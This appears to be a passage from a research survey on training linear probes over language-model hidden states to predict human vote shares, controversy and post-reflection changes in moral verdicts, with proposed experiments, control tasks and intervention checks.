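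Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, developed checks for CCS probes and applied them to 16 models. They paired harmful statements about social groups with safe ones, some of which differed only by the word "not", and measured how often a probe accepted or rejected both. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The scores got worse in models that had separated harmful statements from safe ones consistently, which suggests that those probes were responding to the negation. These checks can expose a probe that contradicts itself, but they can't show whose opinion it follows, because a probe that tracked one person's opinion would pass as long as that person was consistent.

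The problem also affects probes trained with labels. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained three kinds of probe on uncontroversial actions, such as lying to a supervisor about being sick. They told the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, and applied the same probes to 300 actions on contested topics such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions.

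For actions that conservatives would be expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% with the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and 67–97% with the conservative one. The probes were the same for both personas, but the same sentence produced hidden states on opposite sides of the probe's boundary.

This is partly because the personas change how concepts relate to each other. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words on two scales, from liberal to conservative and from good to bad. With no persona, the two scales were almost uncorrelated (0.02). With the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (0.75), and with the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were also nearer "good" (0.79).

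Without a persona, the probes rated most of the liberal positions acceptable, in line with the model's own answers, so leaving out the persona doesn't produce a neutral reading. On uncontroversial actions, the probes were about 99% accurate without a persona and stayed highly accurate with either one, because liberals and conservatives agree about those cases. A probe tested only on filtered items like those in ETHICS could therefore look reliable even if its readings of contested items depended on the persona.

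The study doesn't show how well either persona matches real voters, because a language model guessed which positions each side would endorse. Based on these results, a probe's score for a contested act should be reported with a description of the prompt.

*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by using the model's own opinion as the label. The researchers first forced each model to choose a side on a question, then trained probes to detect whether a user's request agreed with that choice. The probes did much better than chance on moral questions. A probe trained on one type of request also worked on others, whether the model was arguing for a position, discussing a hypothetical case or advising someone. Such a probe could detect the model's opinion accurately and still be a poor guide to what people think. If a model always clears the man in the wedding story, the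 probe would not reveal that 60% of readers blame him.

### The missing probe of human disagreement

None of these studies trained a probe on people's vote shares:

| Study | What the labels record | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Liga and colleagues | Which version of a phrase is better, and by what standard | Researchers' pairs, kept if at least four of five annotators agreed |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Whether a sentence has moral content of a given kind | Pairs written and filtered by a language model |
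| *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* | Which foundation a scenario violates | Vignettes based on the theory, extended by a language model and checked by people |
| Xu and colleagues | The correct answer in each part of ETHICS | Items on which annotators agreed |
| Huang and colleagues | How much each step of reasoning draws on five theories | A language model's ratings |
| Sadiekh and colleagues | Whether a statement is harmful or safe (for testing only) | Researchers' pairs |
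| Kozlowski and colleagues | Whether an uncontroversial action is acceptable | Pairs written by a language model |
| *Advising or Convincing?* | Whether a request agrees with the model's position | The model's own forced choice |

No published study appears to have used a language model's hidden states to predict how people divide over a moral verdict. Studies of other kinds of judgment have only come close. *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, for example, trained a small network on fixed embeddings to predict how people's ratings of politeness would divide.

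Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, predicted from a text how much people would disagree about whether it was offensive, hateful or toxic. Their predictions had a moderate positive correlation with the actual variance of the ratings. Predicting the variance directly worked about as well as predicting the whole distribution and calculating the variance from it. They also devised an "Opposition Index" to measure how far annotators take opposing views of a text. Texts with a high index were harder to predict, and the models often underestimated the opposition. This is discouraging for contested moral cases, where researchers want to detect the opposing views.

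A model's predictions can also correlate well with human disagreement but get the amount of disagreement wrong, which is why Ni and colleagues measure correlation and amount separately. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of people will blame the man in the wedding story and 99% will blame the man with the diary, when the true figures are 60% and 97%. The model correctly ranks the wedding story as more divisive but underestimates the disagreement in both cases.

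*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* trained a model on votes from five readers per tweet on whether the tweet made an argument with an unstated premise. The model outputs a Beta distribution, which separates controversy from model uncertainty. The same kind of output would suit a moral probe, although these votes are about argument structure rather than right and wrong.

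*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) used hidden states to predict the spread of a model's own answers. Semantic entropy is high when a model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning, not just in wording. The probes could estimate it from the last token of the question, before the model began to answer. This makes it plausible that hidden states also contain information about how people would divide, but a probe trained on the model's own spread would not find it reliably. If the model always gives the same verdict on a story, such a probe should predict zero, no matter how evenly people are split.

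## Training a probe on vote distributions and testing it on reflected judgments

Researchers could train a probe on moral vote shares with data and methods that already exist. To find out whether hidden states also help to predict reflected judgments, they would need people's verdicts on many stories before and after reflection. Most of the steps have precedents, but nobody appears to have put them together:

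| Step | Has anyone done it? |
|---|---|
| Select moral stories with at least 50 votes each | Yes |
| Fit linear probes to hidden states for moral texts | Yes, with labels other than vote shares |
| Fit a probe to the vote shares of moral verdicts | Apparently not |
| Add a second output for controversy | For ratings of chatbot replies, but apparently not in a moral probe |
| Collect verdicts before and after reflection, with a comparison group | Yes, but with too few questions or too few readers per story |
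| Predict the change in verdicts from hidden states | Apparently not |
| Run control tasks and edit hidden states | For other probes |

### Fitting the probe

The forum behind Scruples has enough stories with many votes. Chen and colleagues drew their 135 stories from 102,998 posts, of which 9,998 had at least 50 usable verdicts. For an evenly divided story, 50 independent votes give a standard error of 7 percentage points, compared with 18 points for eight votes. The posts date from 2013 to April 2020, so a current model may have memorised many of the verdicts. Memorisation is acceptable for training the probe, but the test stories should be newer than the model's training data.

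The researcher then adds the same question, such as "Was the author in the wrong?", to every story, runs each text through the language model, and stores each layer's hidden state at the last token. The prompt should not assign a persona, because Kozlowski and colleagues found that a political persona can move the same sentence across a probe's boundary. There is no fixed rule for choosing the layer, so a researcher can try several on a development set. Xu and colleagues, for example, compared their probes at a layer 65% of the way through each model, but measured conflict between them at 90%.

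Let $h_i$ be the hidden state for story $i$ and $y_i$ the share of voters who blamed the author. The probe predicts

$$\hat p_i = \sigma(w\cdot h_i+b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)}},$$

and training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the soft-label loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\Big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Apart from the last term, story $i$ changes the weights in proportion to $(y_i-\hat p_i)\,h_i$, which moves the probe's output $\hat p_i$ towards the vote share $y_i$. A researcher who also wants the probe to represent model uncertainty can use the Dirichlet-multinomial loss instead.

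The term $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ penalises large weights. Without it, a probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers could fit almost any shares for 4,000 training stories, even if the shares were random. The researcher also uses the development set to choose $\lambda$.

On the test stories, the researcher compares the probe's cross-entropy with the score from always predicting the forum's average share and with the estimated score of an oracle that knows the true shares. Lourie and colleagues rescaled their models' raw scores before comparing them, because many models are overconfident or underconfident. They also tested classifiers that saw only features of style, such as punctuation. A vote-share probe should beat simple models like these. Otherwise, the language model's hidden states add nothing to the surface features of the text.

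The probe also needs testing on other communities. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, asked 29 students in a local study and 234 online workers from various countries the same yes-or-no questions about what one should do. About half of the students approved of eating meat, compared with about 90% of the online workers. A probe that predicted the students' answer perfectly would be about 40 percentage points off for the workers.

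Some communities may be harsher than others on every story. A researcher can allow for this by refitting the slope and intercept applied to the probe's raw score, using a few dozen stories judged by the new community. If that removes most of the error, the probe ranks the stories correctly and only the general level of blame differs. If it doesn't, the two communities disagree about which conduct is worse.

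The most similar published probes are in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026). They are linear probes trained on 16,135 actions from Social Chemistry 101 to predict ten graded scores, one for each virtue or vice in Moral Foundations Theory. In the best of 23 models, the probes explained 26% of the variance in the scores, and 34% for care and harm. Each score came from a single worker, who rated the action and estimated how many people would agree. One worker's ratings are noisy, so no probe could have explained all of the variance. Vote shares from 50 people would be less noisy, but these results suggest that a linear probe might still explain only part of their variance.

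### Two meanings of 0.5

A probe outputs 0.5 when $w\cdot h+b$ is zero. This can happen when a story contains strong reasons for blame and equally strong reasons against it. If $b$ is near zero, it can also happen when the text contains hardly any reasons of either kind. The output alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

Whether people split evenly on neutral items depends on the question they answer. If they are asked whether an author was in the wrong, readers of a harmless story will mostly say no, so the share of yes votes will be near 0. Votes on neutral items are close to evenly split when people have to choose the worse of two harmless acts, or when "yes" and "no" both seem odd. In the online sample of Schramowski and colleagues, about 55% said yes to killing time and about 50% to having a gun for self-defence. People presumably split over the gun because they disagreed, and over killing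 time because it hardly seemed a moral matter.

The team had also found a "moral direction" in BERT without using these votes. Along this direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, killing time scored 0.4 and the gun scored −0.7. BERT therefore represented the two phrases differently even though their vote shares were almost equal. Training a probe on those shares would push it to give both phrases similar scores despite this difference.

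Calculating entropy from the probe's output doesn't help, because every item at 0.5 gets the maximum entropy. Combining a rating with an estimate of agreement, as Li and colleagues did, creates a similar ambiguity, because a minor wrong that everyone recognises and a serious one that many people would excuse could get the same score.

### A second output for controversy

A second output for the probe, with its own weights, could predict how much people disagree, but it would need more information than yes-or-no votes contain. If a share $p$ votes yes, the variance of the votes is $p(1-p)$, so it can be calculated from the first output.

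The forum's five verdicts are more informative. Let $a$ be the share who blame the author, alone or with others, and $o$ the share who blame only the other party. One output can predict the balance, $a-o$, and the other the opposition, $4ao$, which runs from 0 to 1. These invented stories all have the same balance:

| Story | Blame the author | Blame only the other party | Blame nobody | Need more information | Balance | Opposition |
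|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 48% | 48% | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0.92 |
| Ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 5% | 45% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neutral | 3% | 3% | 92% | 2% | 0 | 0.004 |

With $N$ independent votes, the observed opposition is on average $(N-1)/N$ of its true value. Multiplying it by $N/(N-1)$ corrects this bias, which would otherwise make threads with few comments look less controversial than they are. A bigger problem is that people rarely post neutral stories on a forum about quarrels, so researchers would have to write some and collect votes on them.

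Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested second outputs on reward models, which score chatbot replies. Three to five annotators had compared or rated each pair of replies. Most of their disagreements involved matters such as length, format or a vague request. The team measured how well each model identified pairs on which annotators had strong and opposite preferences, using ROC AUC, where guessing scores 0.5:

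| What the model predicts for each reply | ROC AUC, first dataset | ROC AUC, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A single reward | 0.40–0.49 | 0.48–0.49 |
| A mean and a variance, earlier method | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| A mean and a variance, new method | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| The share of each rating from 1 to 5 | Not tested | 0.65 |

The earlier method comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). When each reply got a single reward, a small difference between two replies' rewards did not indicate that people disagreed about them. Predicting a variance helped detect disagreement, and models using the new method predicted which reply people preferred as well as before. But 0.65 is still too low for a reliable detector. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models rather than fitting probes to an unchanged model, so a moral probe could do better or worse.

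To test a second output on moral cases, a researcher would need neutral, ambiguous and divisive items. An ambiguous item leaves out a fact that would settle the matter for most people. For example, a woman takes £50 from her flatmate's drawer, and readers aren't told whether she had permission. The researcher writes one version with permission and one without, and collects new votes on both. Supplying the fact should make the votes lopsided and lower the predicted opposition. Adding a detail to a divisive item, such as the date of the invitation in the wedding story, should leave both the votes and the prediction roughly where they were. For neutral items, the prediction should stay close to zero.

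The ambiguous items matter because vagueness may be easier to detect than moral conflict. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) found that linear probes could distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones with high accuracy, even when given only a few dimensions of the hidden state. A probe meant to detect controversy might therefore be responding to missing information.

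### Two stories that start at 60%

A second output still describes only people's first verdicts. Suppose a man sells his late mother's piano and mentions, near the end of a long post, that his sister had asked to keep it. At first, 60% of readers blame him. During discussion, readers who missed that sentence learn about the sister's request, and the share rises to 90%. The wedding case also starts at 60%, but its readers already know the facts, and the share stays at 60% after discussion.

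| | Wedding | Piano |
|---|---|---|
| Share who blame the man at first | 60% | 60% |
| Output of a perfect vote-share probe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Entropy of the first votes | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Share who blame him after discussion | 60% | 90% |
| Error if the probe's output is used to predict the later share | 0 points | 30 points |

The probe exactly predicts the first share, which is what it was trained to do. The model's hidden states for the two stories may well differ, since only one text contains an easily missed fact. But the probe can learn to use that difference only from second verdicts, not from the first votes.

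People can also change their verdicts without changing the overall share. In the wedding case, 60% would still blame the man if 20 of the 60 people who had blamed him now cleared him and 20 of the 40 who had cleared him now blamed him. Researchers should therefore keep both of each person's verdicts and calculate the shift in the overall share as well as the fraction of people who changed sides.

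### The before-and-after test

An experiment to find out whether hidden states predict what reflection does could run as follows:

1. Choose about 300 stories, most of them contested, that already have at least 50 votes from other people.
2. Recruit new readers for each story, record their private verdicts, and assign them at random to a reflection group or a repeat group.
3. Give the reflection group the best arguments for each side and time to discuss them. Give the repeat group an unrelated task of the same length.
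4. Ask everyone for a second private verdict a week later.
5. Test whether hidden states improve predictions of the reflection group's extra change on stories the probe has not seen.

If $R$ is the share of the reflection group who blame the author of story $i$, and $C$ is the share of the repeat group, the extra change is

$$D_i = (R_i^{\text{after}}-R_i^{\text{before}})-(C_i^{\text{after}}-C_i^{\text{before}}).$$

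The repeat group controls for changes in vote shares that happen without reflection. Suppose each of 100 readers has a 50% chance of blaming the author on any day. If 60 of them happen to blame him the first time, about 50 will do so the second time. This is regression to the mean, and a researcher who selects stories because 60% of the first votes blamed the author will see a lot of it. Readers in the repeat group waver in the same way, so subtracting their change removes this effect on average.

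People in the repeat group may think about the questions on their own during the week, as many of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reported doing. $D_i$ therefore measures the effect of organised reflection beyond that of unprompted thinking. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the control group answered again immediately, and some participants questioned the point of repeating a judgment without new information. A week's delay might make the second question seem less odd.

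The researcher then fits a regression,

$$D_i = \beta_0+\beta_1 p_i+\beta_2 H_i+\beta_3\log \ell_i+\tau_{k(i)}+u\cdot g_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the initial share, $H_i$ is controversy measured as entropy, $\ell_i$ is the story's length, and $\tau_{k(i)}$ is an adjustment for its topic. The vector $g_i$ is a compressed version of the hidden state, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. With only 300 stories, the full hidden state has far too many dimensions. Principal component analysis can reduce it to about 20 numbers by finding the directions in which hidden states vary most. That step needs no verdicts, so it can use thousands of other stories. The question is whether including $u\cdot g_i$ reduces the error on new stories compared with the same regression without it.

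The initial share $p_i$ should come from the earlier voters, not from the people in the experiment. Otherwise, a chance excess of blame in the reflection group's first votes could raise $p_i$ and lower $D_i$, which would make the two correlated even if reflection had no effect.

Each story needs many readers. Suppose 40% of the reflection group and 20% of the repeat group change their verdicts, about equally often in each direction. With $n$ readers in each group, the standard error of $D_i$ is about $\sqrt{0.6/n}$, or 8 points for 100 readers. If the true effects of reflection vary between stories with a standard deviation of 10 points, a perfect predictor of those effects could explain about 62% of the variance in $D_i$. Chen and colleagues had about eight judgments per story in each of their four groups, which was enough to compare the groups overall. With eight readers per group, the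 standard error would be 27 points, and a perfect predictor could explain only about 12% of the variance.

Such an experiment would be expensive but feasible. Chen and colleagues paid each participant £1.95 to judge two stories twice, which took a median of 14 minutes. At that rate, having 200 readers judge each of 300 stories would cost £58,500 before fees. The discussions and the second session a week later would probably make the total several times higher.

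A positive result could reflect social pressure as well as reasons, since the experiments on groups showed that discussion can change people's judgments through both. To help separate the two, researchers could add a third group that reads the arguments alone. If hidden states predicted changes only among people who had talked to others, conformity would be the likelier explanation. Researchers should also ask the language model directly what share of people would blame the author after discussion. If its answers predict the changes as well as the regression does, the probe has no practical advantage.

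A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the information might be absent from the hidden states or present in a form that a linear probe on 20 compressed numbers would miss. With 300 test stories, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16 between predicted and actual changes, so it could easily miss a weaker one.

### Control tasks

A probe might succeed for uninteresting reasons, such as memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how to check for this in probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help on this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call the difference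 in accuracy between the real task and the control task "selectivity".

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were about equally accurate, but the neural network could memorise so well that its accuracy was much weaker evidence of grammatical information in the hidden states. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer of the language model ELMo than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

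This control doesn't transfer directly to moral stories, because each story appears only once, while words recur in the test data. If every story had its own random vote share, no probe could predict the shares of new stories, so every probe would pass the check. The control has to assign random vote shares by a feature that stories share, such as topic or length.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes controls that could serve as a model for this. Its probes read hidden states at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, so they could get much of the answer from position alone. One control gave each position a random label, shared by all states at that position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the study's main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

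For vote shares, the first control would assign one random share to each combination of topic and length. A probe that did well on it would be good at recognising topic and length, which could explain some of its success on the real votes. The second control would shuffle the real shares among stories of similar topic and length. A probe that did better on the real shares than on the shuffled ones must have learned something about individual stories. To check predictions of $D_i$, the researcher would shuffle the changes among stories with similar topics, lengths and initial shares.

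Vote shares are numbers rather than categories, so the comparison needs a measure of error instead of accuracy. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses

$$\text{error reduction} = 1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}},$$

averaging the control over ten random shuffles. If a probe's average error is 12 points on real shares and 18 points on shuffled ones, the error reduction is one third.

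When Xu and colleagues paraphrased their test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions were only weakly correlated. A vote-share probe should therefore also be tested on paraphrased stories, with a sample of new votes to check that people judge both versions alike.

### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can pass all these checks by reading information that the model never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined models that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the hidden state that corresponded to the objects, but replacing those parts no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes could read little about the count from them.

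An intervention tests for use by changing the hidden state and measuring what happens to the output. If $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one, a researcher can remove that direction with

$$h' = h-(\hat w\cdot h)\,\hat w$$

and let the model continue from $h'$. The direction has to be stable for this to mean much. Reblitz-Richardson, whose probes had far more parameters than training texts, checked stability by resampling the training pairs 200 times, retraining the probe and comparing the directions. An average cosine above 0.8 counted as stable.

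Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, intervened on a probe that reads whether a factual statement is true. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and divided its hidden state into features. Some features aligned closely with the probe's direction, and some had a strong influence on the answer, but the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. The team then removed equally large sets of features:

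| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| On both lists | 13–27% |
| Aligned with the probe only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it. Removing the features aligned only with the probe changed the probe's reading the most but affected the answers much less. In one test of the features on both lists, the edit changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", without making the answers more accurate.

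A similar edit to a moral model could make every verdict harsher without affecting controversy, so the researcher needs a more specific prediction. Suppose the model is asked what percentage of people would blame each man, and it outputs 60% for the wedding and 97% for the diary. If the model uses the probe's controversy direction, removing that direction should bring the two estimates closer together, with a majority still blaming each man. Removing random directions should have a much smaller effect. If nothing changes, the hidden state may still contain the same information elsewhere.

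Published interventions on moral probes give mixed results. When Xu and colleagues pushed hidden states along their probes' directions, the models changed how often they preferred option A to option B, but their moral accuracy did not improve. Liga and colleagues could read which standard a phrase involved, yet removing that information weakened moral verdicts only slightly. Li and colleagues instead trained four models to give the moral answers people prefer. This raised the models' accuracy to between 69% and 78%, but hardly changed how closely the arrangement of their hidden states matched people's ratings.

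Forecasting people's judgments doesn't require any of these interventions. If hidden states predict which verdicts will change, the forecast is useful even if the model doesn't use that information when it answers. The interventions are necessary when a developer wants to edit the model along the probe's direction, or to claim that the model's own verdicts depend on that direction.
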